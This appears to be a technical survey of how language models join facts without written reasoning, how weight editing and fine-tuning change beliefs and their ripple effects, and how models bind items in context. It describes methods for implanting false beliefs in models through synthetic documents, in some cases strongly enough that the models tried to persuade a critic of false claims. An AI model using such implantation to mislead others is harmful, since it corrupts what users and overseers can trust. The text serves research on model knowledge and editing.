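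This means the failure occurs in the upper layers, not in the first step. When the model learns "Tern Labs is based in Bodø" as a single fact, the name "Tern Labs" is in the input. The lower layers look up the town, and by layer 5 the state represents Bodø. The upper layers only have to turn that state into the output "Bodø". In the two-hop question, "Tern Labs" is not in the input. It first appears as an internal state at layer 5, above the layers that hold the fact about its location. The upper layers now have to work out Bodø from Tern Labs and "based in", which no training example required them to do for an isolated fact.

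Two results support this explanation. For single facts, a simple linear formula could almost perfectly predict the final state from the state at layer 5, which fits the idea that the upper layers only translate. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions. More directly, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, presenting the entity and the relation as internal states instead of symbols. Accuracy on the two failing groups rose substantially, even though this training included no new two-hop questions.

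The explanation also fits the results of Balesni and colleagues better than storage order does. Their test birthplaces were all isolated facts in this sense, because no training question required the model to reach Hay through Russ. Confining the birthplaces to higher layers wouldn't have helped, since those layers still learned them from text that contained the word "Hay". A real fact about Scala is different, because pre-training text probably contains many sentences that describe Scala without naming it and then say something about it. These would give the upper layers practice. If so, models should fail to join a real first fact to an invented second one. The mixed tests by Balesni and colleagues all had the invented fact first, so they don't test this prediction.

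### Running the same layers twice

If the forward pass has already gone past the layers that store a fact, one remedy is to run those layers again. A looped model does this by passing the output of a group of layers through the same layers a second time, with the same weights. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their model the same weights as the bottom four. On the second pass, the internal state representing "Tern Labs" reaches the layers that store the location of Tern Labs.

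This helps only if those layers can use the state. Sharing weights seems to push the model towards a common format. In the standard model, the bridge entity's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about 0 (where 1 means the same direction) with the state the same entity produces at layer 1 when it is in the input. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81.

Zhang and colleagues tested looping with two designs, one like GPT-2 and one like Llama, on the made-up symbols and on natural-language questions based on Wikidata:

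| Looped model | Both practised | First isolated | Second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, natural language | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, natural language | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The improvement is large, but these models are small and loop only once. Their training data also contained about seven two-hop questions for every practised fact, a ratio that may be much lower in real text.

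In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used less two-hop training and got a much worse result. Their training data contained two separate sets of 5,000 facts, but only 10,000 two-hop questions, all about the first set. On questions about the second set, a plain looped model, an ordinary eight-layer model and an earlier looped design called DiscoLoop never got more than 1.2% right. All three also scored below 32% on new questions about the first set, so this is partly a failure to learn two-hop reasoning at all. Zhang and Chen accept that a looped model can succeed with many more two-hop examples per fact.

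They then built a family of looped models, called Baton, that needs fewer examples. After the first pass, a Baton model turns its prediction at a given position back into the vector it uses for that word in the input:

φ(h) = Σ q(v | h) W(v), summed over all tokens v,

where h is the internal state, q(v | h) is the probability of token v given that state, and W(v) is the input vector for v. If the first pass predicts "Tern Labs" with near certainty, φ(h) is almost exactly the vector for "Tern Labs", and the second pass can read it as if the name had been in the question. This is close to writing the bridge entity down, except that the word never appears in the output. Two of the three versions answered 98 to 100% of the questions about the second half.

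They achieved this by training on only the final answer, which is not how language models are normally trained. Ordinary training makes a model predict every token, and this interferes with the first step. After "Ilse Marrow's firm's", the next word in the text might be "town" or "founder" or "logo". The model's state should represent Tern Labs there, but training pushes it to predict one of these words instead. One Baton version's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0% when Zhang and Chen switched to ordinary training. When they removed only that prediction from the training objective, its peak accuracy rose to between 81 and 98%.

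Even then, accuracy fell to 13% or less by the end of training. Another version computes the bridge entity in a separate stream that has no words to predict. Its accuracy peaked at 78% on average under ordinary training, then also declined in most runs. During the decline, it could still recall both facts but failed at the second step. Zhang and Chen ruled out two possible causes related to the particular training sentences, but the decline remained.

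### Does the answer wait for the bridge entity?

All this assumes that a model finds the bridge entity before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that this holds in general. They tested the pre-trained models GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on real-world questions with up to four hops. To read an internal state, they copied it into a different prompt, designed to make the model describe what the state represents, and looked for the entities' names in the description. They recorded the earliest layer at which each entity could be read this way.

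On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last word of the question from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was readable at the subject's name from layer 5.6. If the model had to complete each step before starting the next, the answer should have become readable last. The answer's tendency to appear early was weaker in GPT-J, where the first bridge entity was readable well before the answer on average (layer 5.4 against 9.5) in results not yet filtered for noisy descriptions.

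Liu and colleagues propose that a model's lower layers recall many entities associated with the words of a question at once. These can include the final answer before the model has worked out the steps in between. Attention in the upper layers then picks out the answer from these entities. In GPT-J, disturbing the early states at the end of the question did more damage than disturbing those at the subject's name, so the model seems to have answered from loose associations without working through the steps. The stronger Llama 3 relied much more on the subject.

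They also found that Llama 3 knew both facts behind 420 two-hop questions it got wrong, compared with 609 it got right. When it failed, the later entities were harder to read in the early layers, and the right answer often didn't stand out in the upper ones. This suggests that a model can know a fact when asked directly but not retrieve it strongly enough when answering a longer question.

The two accounts predict different things. If Zhang and colleagues are right, failure depends on whether the second fact was used as a second step in training, and a question's wording shouldn't matter much. If Liu and colleagues are right, failure depends on how strongly the whole question is associated with the answer, so wording and familiar associations should matter a lot. Their account also predicts that a model will fail to join two invented facts, because nothing in a question about Russ is associated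 with Showing.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues found no inversion in two-hop questions, the only kind Zhang and colleagues studied. Liu's group also regards step-by-step recall as one path a model can take, and often the most probable one. Their questions concern real people and places, whose names may well have appeared together in training text, so when an answer becomes readable before the bridge entity, the model could be using the kind of shortcut that Yang and colleagues tried to exclude.

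The evidence therefore favours the layer mismatch as an explanation for failures on questions that offer no shortcut. Broad recall plausibly describes how pre-trained models handle familiar facts, where they can combine real steps with association. A good test would look for inversion in three- and four-hop questions about facts that never occur together.

### How far scale has moved the result

By January 2026, the best models could do a fair amount of latent reasoning about well-known facts. One set of test questions chains facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The questions also have many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. These are the best results for three models when they had to answer immediately:

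| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Newer models weren't always better; Opus 4.5, for example, did worse than Opus 4. Not knowing the separate facts doesn't explain the failures, since Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

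The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler tokens, which are meaningless text added after the question (here, the numbers from 1 to 300). Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. Filler gives the model more token positions at which to compute, but no intermediate results or extra layers, so the benefit presumably comes from looking up more things in parallel.

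Filler also helps some models with arithmetic. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), counting from 1 to 100 before answering improved Gemini 3 and Claude Opus the most, while GLM-5 did not improve significantly.

Hidden reasoning could have raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores. Users can't switch off the model's written reasoning, so the test started its reply for it and counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back. The chance-level scores on four-hop questions suggest that hidden reasoning didn't play a large part. Scores also depended on the choice of facts. With more prominent facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

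These models are worse at chaining facts than at recalling several independently. Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89% when they had to recall two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, and add them. Accuracy dropped to 7% and 36% when they had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which takes one more step.

Training experiments suggest why each extra step is so much harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

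Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, shows how late the ability to join two facts appears in ordinary pre-training. He trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens of web text. His test puts all the facts in the prompt, so the models don't have to recall anything from training. They read the birth years of three people, then read that three new people were each born in the same year as a different one of the first three, and have to say when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Yet without that text, every model could retrieve a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time.

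Allen-Zhu tested the models before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuned products of the same size may do better. He recommends mixing simple two-hop examples into pre-training from early on, as Zhang and colleagues' account would also suggest.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, goes well beyond the January results. Subramani compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions, running each at least 20 times. He told the models to answer with their very first token, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any run. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport. Subramani made the question longer by describing the city less and less directly:

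| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but the river is "the longest through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but Ulm is "Einstein's birth city" | 20% | 0% |

He puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. This was an informal test with hand-written questions, and a model may be able to skip some of the steps. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) supports the finding with a broader set of tasks. Astra came close to the maximum score without written reasoning and did much better than earlier models at looking up chains of facts. The paper estimates that Astra can do about half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Subramani's estimate for earlier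 models is two to three minutes.

All of Subramani's factual questions rely on facts that Astra could have learned in pre-training, so they don't show that it could find Bodø in one pass after learning about Marrow and Tern Labs from separate fine-tuning documents.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looped layers. Subramani thinks looping may be responsible, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers and can pass on much more information than a single written token. He thinks depth alone is an unlikely explanation, since Astra's longest chain of computation is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building language models, points out that looped layers add hidden computation in the same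 way as ordinary layers, and argues that a larger model would have the same effect.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the two are equivalent. Their standard and looped models both ran eight layers of computation, but only the looped one could use an isolated fact for the second step. But Zhang and Chen's plain looped model failed almost completely when it had fewer training examples. Looping lets a model reuse a stored fact, though the model still has to learn to do so from its training data. Astra probably differs from Sol in its training as well as its design, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

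## When one fact is changed, do the beliefs that rest on it change too?

So far, the facts about Marrow and Tern Labs have been new to the model and haven't replaced anything it believed. If Tern Labs moves from Bodø to Bergen, a model that learned the old address in training has to replace a belief. As in the earlier example of a move to Tromsø, its answers about the firm's town and county should change, this time to Bergen and Vestland. Its answers about the founder and country should stay the same, as should everything it knows about Bodø itself. The move leaves some questions open, such as whether Marrow now lives in Bergen too.

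### Two ways to replace a fact

Weight editing alters a small part of the network to change one fact. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, describe how the most common methods do this. The small neural network in each layer ends with a matrix W, which turns an input vector k (the key) into an output vector v (the value). Editing methods treat W as a lookup table in which the key stands for a subject and the value for a fact about it. They read the key for Tern Labs at the last token of its name, then search for a new value v* that makes "Bergen" a probable continuation of "Tern Labs is based in". Then they calculate a change Δ to the matrix so that

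(W + Δ)k = v*.

The smallest change that achieves this also shifts the output for every other key that overlaps with k, in proportion to the overlap. Wang and Sun call this kind of interference entanglement. AlphaEdit, one of the strongest of these methods, limits these side effects by allowing only changes that preserve the outputs for a collection of unrelated keys.

The other approach, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on many texts that take the new fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, including the fact's background and likely consequences. A language model then plans, writes and revises varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers train on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary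 web pages. For Tern Labs, the documents might include a report on the move and an interview with an employee who has just found a flat in Bergen.

### Testing the ripples

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests what else changes after an edit. It covers recent real changes and false replacements for facts about random and popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. They count only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand.

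The questions fall into six categories. The table illustrates them with Tern Labs and gives the scores that Park, Kim and Jo measured for AlphaEdit on 100 edits of popular facts, where 1 is perfect:

| Category | Example | Right answer | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | In which county is Tern Labs? | Vestland | 0.210 |
| Compositionality I | Which airport serves the town where Tern Labs is based? | Flesland | 0.482 |
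| Compositionality II | In which town is the firm that Ilse Marrow founded? | Bergen | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | Where is Tern Laboratories based? | Bergen | 1.000 |
| Preservation | After the firm adds a co-founder, who else founded it? | Ilse Marrow | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | Who founded Tern Labs? | Ilse Marrow | 0.597 |

The scores of exactly 0 and 1 may be based on few questions. For popular facts, for example, RippleEdits has only about one preservation question for every two edits.

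A developer who checked only the edited sentence would miss these failures. When Park, Kim and Jo used AlphaEdit to change 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer to 97% of the edited prompts and 89% of their paraphrases. Those prompts all name the subject, which produces the key for the edited entry. The question about Marrow's firm doesn't contain the words "Tern Labs", so the model may never produce that key. As with the two-hop failures in the previous section, the model may form its internal representation of Tern Labs too late, or in the wrong format, to use the edited entry. The county question does name the firm, but the search for v* only made "Bergen" more probable and did nothing to make "Vestland" follow.

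Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures of Meta's LLaMA 7B after edits with ROME, an earlier method of the same kind. The model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it gave an evasive reply such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong or unrelated answer. So in most of these failures the old conclusion was gone, but the correct new one had not replaced it. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on LLaMA on average.

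### Is there always a right answer?

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers often can't say what an edited model should believe. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. If it learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it has no reason to prefer one new address over another. Philosophers have tried to choose between such possibilities by asking which would change the actual world least, but they don't agree on how to measure this.

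Editing makes the problem worse by leaving out context. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who says so and what happened to the one in Seattle. An editing method typically gets only the prompt "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London". Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few steps of training on such a pair would cause belief revision. Pre-training and fine-tuning both use fixed data, so neither requires a model to learn how to revise its beliefs as the world changes.

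In one RippleEdits example, the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince. If siblings share a mother, either Prince's mother or Carminowe's must change. Cohen and colleagues reasonably expect Prince's to stay the same, but the edit doesn't require this, and half-siblings may have different mothers. Some low scores for logical generalisation may therefore partly reflect debatable marking.

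But the same edit should also change the answer to a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Prince founded that label, so the answers should now include Carminowe, whoever his mother is. This question is of the second compositional kind, on which AlphaEdit scored zero, and the argument of Hase and colleagues doesn't justify that failure.

Hase and colleagues also built a test with exact right answers. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world with known regularities, such as that people who studied at a certain school of architecture are likely to be architects. They then fitted a Bayesian statistical model to the same sentences to calculate the exact probability that every related claim should have after each edit. If 80% of the school's known graduates were architects, an edit adding that someone studied there should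 bring the language model's probability that this person is an architect close to 80%. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones. Ambiguity can't explain this result, though the model and its world were much simpler than real ones.

### Damage to facts that should stay

An edit can also change too much. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. On average, about 63% of the related facts that should have changed did, but the model also lost about 65% of the facts it had known and should have kept. Damage was more common where the keys of the facts to be kept lay close together, as one would expect if a single change to a matrix affects every overlapping key. This is only a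 correlation, because Huang and colleagues didn't vary the overlap themselves.

Fine-tuning causes similar damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, linked 432,562 verified facts into a network in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They fine-tuned four recent models from the Qwen and Gemma families on false replacements, such as Lyon for Paris as the capital of France. Each update used 150 questions and answers about the new "fact", plus 500 on other matters to limit side effects. They then retested facts up to five links away that the model had answered correctly before. The share that became wrong is the flip rate. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

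| Links from the changed fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.9% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 74.6% |
| With popular facts as anchors | 81.1% | 66.1% | 69.5% | 63.4% | 63.9% |

The anchors in the second row are a small set of questions about unrelated popular facts. Training penalises any change in the model's output on these questions. A fact counts as popular here if its answer is also the answer to many other facts in the network. Anchoring popular facts worked better than anchoring random or rare ones, but most of the tested facts still flipped.

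This model was affected more than the others. In a larger pool of tests, the flip rate was 52% for Qwen3.5-9B and 21% for Gemma 4 31B. The flip rate is also only slightly lower for facts five links away than for facts two links away, which suggests that much of the damage doesn't spread along the links between facts. If it did, we would expect the flip rate to fall much more with distance.

In all four models, popular facts were more likely to flip than rare ones. The evidence is mixed for the separate claim in the paper's title that changing a popular fact does more damage elsewhere. In the anchoring experiment without anchors, the average flip rate was 80.5% after changes to popular facts but 85.1% after changes to rare ones.

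The proposed explanation is that popular facts share their retrieval pathways with many other facts, so changing one disturbs the others. To test this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how much an update changed the model's attention to the entity named in a question. For immediate neighbours, updates to popular facts changed attention more than updates to less popular ones in all three models. The results were inconsistent at greater distances, so the explanation doesn't yet account for most of the damage in the table.

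### Writing out the consequences, or learning to produce them

One remedy is to work out the consequences of a new fact and edit them in along with it. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) finds rules for this in Wikidata, a public database of facts. If Wikidata often links a person to the same country both by nationality and through their city of birth, the route through the city becomes a candidate rule. The method then uses a language model to select the candidates that generally hold. For the move to Bergen, a suitable rule would be that a firm is in the county of its town. The method would prompt the model for Bergen's county, get "Vestland", and edit both the new town and the new county into the weights.

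With MEMIT, a method related to AlphaEdit, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%. Success on the edited fact fell from 99.8% to 90.0% because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly. A corrected version brought it back to 98.2%. Dong and colleagues then removed questions that depended on facts the model lacked. On the remaining questions, the corrected version scored 19.5% without the rules and 71.0% with them, so the model often had the facts it needed but didn't combine them with the edit.

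The rules cover only the consequences they describe. With MEMIT, accuracy on the two compositional categories combined rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. Rules can also be ambiguous, as they are for siblings, so Dong and colleagues keep both possible updates and let the user choose. The number of edits could also grow exponentially as the set of rules expands.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, try to make the update itself carry the consequences. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights, from the sentence containing the new fact. PropMEND passes this gradient through a second network, which alters it before it reaches the model. To train the second network, Liu, Durrett and Choi apply the altered update and then ask the model P questions about what follows from the fact. They adjust the second network to reduce

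L = −(1/P) Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ),

where p(aᵢ | qᵢ) is the probability that the updated model gives to the right answer aᵢ to question qᵢ. An earlier method, MEND, used only paraphrases of the new fact at this stage. When Liu, Durrett and Choi went back to paraphrases in a smaller version of PropMEND, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 10.6%.

In the PropMEND paper's tests, 32% of the RippleEdits questions have an answer that appears word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by repeating the new word. Among questions whose answers should follow from the edit, ordinary training on the new sentence raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 11.6% to 76.0% when the answer could be copied, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% when it could not. PropMEND reached 22.4% on the questions without copyable answers, compared with 12.7% for the best competing way of changing the weights.

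Many of the remaining questions concern obscure facts that so small a model may never have known. Liu, Durrett and Choi therefore made a second test about invented people and companies with links to well-known entities, such as a man born in the United States. One question asks for the currency of the country where he was born. They used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and held some entities and relations back from the second network's training:

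| Questions about | PropMEND | PropMEND, scaled up | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| New entities and new relations | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

The scaled-up version used a second network about 20 times larger and more than seven times as many training examples. It almost solved the familiar cases but made no difference when both the entity and the relation were new. The second network seems to have learned how to propagate particular kinds of fact rather than how to revise beliefs in general. ChainEdit has a similar limit, but its rules are written out, so a developer can see which consequences they cover.

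### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Synthetic documents also supply consequences in advance, but as thousands of examples in varied settings. This can address some of Hase and colleagues' objections. If the documents specify that Marrow stayed in Bodø when the firm moved, the model doesn't have to guess whether Marrow moved with it.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether this produces something like genuine belief. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

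Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. The tasks were to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Models given the prompt or trained on the documents usually answered as if the claim were true. AlphaEdit did poorly, even though the researchers had broken each description into many single-sentence edits. The document-trained models may have had some help, because their training texts could have included some of the consequences tested.

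The prompt's effect often disappeared when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also asked models to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. The document-trained models mostly held on to their claims, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude that they were true. In a separate test of Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning before answering didn't dislodge the implanted beliefs either.

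Finally, they used probes to check whether the model's internal states for implanted claims resembled those for true statements. They often did when the claims were implanted by training on documents, but not when they were implanted by a prompt. This suggests that the prompted model answered as if the claim were true while still representing it as false.

The exceptions were mostly claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probes could also distinguish such claims from genuine knowledge. False but conceivable recent events, such as a golfer turning down a rival league, were much easier to implant. Tern Labs' move to Bergen is similarly conceivable, so document training would probably work well for it.

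### Grafting a belief from one model to another

Document training can also change beliefs unrelated to the documents. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that it makes models more likely to treat made-up things as real, which they call reality drift. After they trained Qwen3-14B on documents about AI systems with unusual habits, such as promoting themselves, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

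They suspect that the documents interfere with post-training, the later fine-tuning that turns a pre-trained base model into an assistant. Researchers usually apply document training to the finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead train the base model on the documents, record the change in its weights, and add that change to the assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ_documents.

This approximates an assistant whose developers had included the documents before post-training, without repeating the post-training. It works only if the two sets of weight changes don't interfere much when added together.

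Grafting reduced the drift considerably. With grafting, the probability for Harry Potter was 25%. On average, the unmodified Qwen model rated real things 87 percentage points more likely to be real than made-up ones. This gap shrank to 31 points after ordinary document training, but only to 70 after grafting. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, grafting undid 37% of the drift.

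Grafting can also weaken what the documents were meant to teach. In a test of belief in five false claims, the grafted Qwen model scored 82 out of 100, against 93 after ordinary document training. Grafted Llama 3.3 70B models showed at least as strong a belief in the documents' invented entities as ordinarily trained ones, but scored much lower on the intended habits, at 42.5 against 74.6. A simpler remedy, which Slocum and colleagues also used, is to start every training document with the same tag, so that the model associates the documents' world with the tag. This removed much of the drift in Qwen, but it also weakened the intended behaviour.

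## How does a model keep track of facts stated in its context?

Models usually draw inferences better from facts in their context than from facts learned through fine-tuning or editing, but they have to find the facts in the context again each time they use them. They are more likely to fail when the text contains many similar facts, or when later sentences change what earlier ones said.

Researchers study this with short stories such as "The key is in Box 1, the cup is in Box 2 and the map is in Box 3." To tell which object is in which box, a model must not only record the words but also link each object to its box internally, which researchers call binding. Models make this link partly with tags for order of mention. The key and Box 1 both get a tag that means "first", and the cup and Box 2 both get one that means "second". When a question mentions Box 2, the model retrieves the "second"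 tag and uses it to find the cup.

### Following a tag back to the item

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps in Llama 3 70B. Their stories have two characters in a restaurant. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

The model answers with an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, which uses two copies of the same tag. One copy, the address, sits next to a piece of information in the story. The other, the pointer, goes to the place where the model will need that information. An attention head at the later place finds the address that matches the pointer and fetches the information beside it.

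The question about Carla takes two lookbacks. The model starts with the tags for Carla and the cup and fetches the tag of the drink that goes with both. It then starts with the drink's tag and fetches the word "coffee":

| Layers | Position in the text | What the internal state contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" in the story | Tags for "second character" and "second container" |
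| 33–38 | "coffee" in the story | Copies of both tags, and a tag for "second drink" |
| By 34 | Last token before the answer | Copies of the tags for Carla and the cup |
| 34–52 | Last token before the answer | The tag for "second drink" |
| From 56 | Last token before the answer | The word "coffee" |

The model reads the story before the question, so labeling the important items lets it answer many possible questions without preparing an answer to each one.

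The best evidence for the tags comes from activation patching. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They ran the model on it and copied the internal state at the last token into the run on the original story. When they copied the state after layer 56, the model output "tea", so by then the state contained the answer itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied state must have encoded something like "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B showed similar mechanisms.

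A "belief" in these stories is what a character thinks, which may differ from what the model treats as true. On this account, the model represents a character's belief by binding the character, the container and the drink. If Bob didn't see Carla fill the cup, no drink has the tags for both Bob and the cup, and the right answer to "What does Bob think the cup contains?" is "unknown".

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know about the coffee. The model seems to handle this with a third lookback, which starts from a tag on the sentence about who can see whom. To test this, the researchers copied internal states from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which he couldn't. Copying the states of the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the states of the question and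 answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, only copying both worked, as one would expect if an address has to match a pointer. The model probably fetches the order tag of the character being watched, but the experiment couldn't confirm this because each story had only two characters.

### Three ways to find the same item

Order of mention explains the models' behaviour well when there are only two or three groups of items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the models combine three mechanisms. The positional mechanism looks for a group by its place in the list. The lexical mechanism uses the item in the question to find its partner. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer from the answer item.

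A pointer from an item to itself helps the model get around a limit of attention, which can't draw on later words. In "Tim loves tea", the model reads "Tim" before "tea", so its internal state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. If someone then asks who loves tea, the model can't search for a name with tea attached. But when it reads "tea", it can copy the pointer from "Tim" to "tea". When it processes the question, it can retrieve the pointer from "tea" and follow it back to "Tim".

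All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of texts like these:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

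They ran the model on the second text, stopped just before it fetched an answer, and copied the internal state at the last token into the run on the first text. If the model uses the position in that state ("second pair"), it will answer "jam". If it uses the word from the question ("Ann"), it will answer "ale". If it follows the pointer to the answer item, it will answer "pie".

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied state might already contain the answer to the second text. So the researchers changed the second text to say that Ann loves cod, which the first text doesn't mention. The model then did not answer "cod" when they copied the same state, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. This suggests that the earlier state contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text, and the later state contained the answer itself.

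In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when it asked for the first.

The researchers describe the mixture with a score for the item in each group i:

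Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and each w is a weight. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support a single item. N is a bell curve centred on p, so the positional mechanism also supports neighbouring items. Its width σ depends on the position and is greater in the middle of the list. For example, a curve with a width of 0.5 has a height of 0.80 at the correct group and 0.11 at the next one. With a width of 3, the heights are 0.133 and 0.126, so position hardly distinguishes the two groups.

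This formula matched Gemma 2 2B's probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only position, with no blur, scored 0.44.

A simple classifier could easily identify the first and last groups in a list from the model's internal states, but the states for the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. To check whether longer texts caused this, the researchers added filler sentences to lists of 3 to 19 groups until they were all as long as the list of 20. The pattern still depended mainly on the number of groups. But when they added 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the lexical mechanism also weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

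The positional mechanism's imprecision doesn't have to cause errors in ordinary texts, where the mechanisms point to the same item. When the researchers made the positional mechanism point to the same item as one of the others, the model consistently chose that item.

### No running record of the boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies texts in which facts change, unlike those discussed so far. The texts describe the contents of seven boxes and then give up to twelve instructions, such as putting a watch into one box, removing a jar from another, or moving an apple between two. They end with words like "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to continue.

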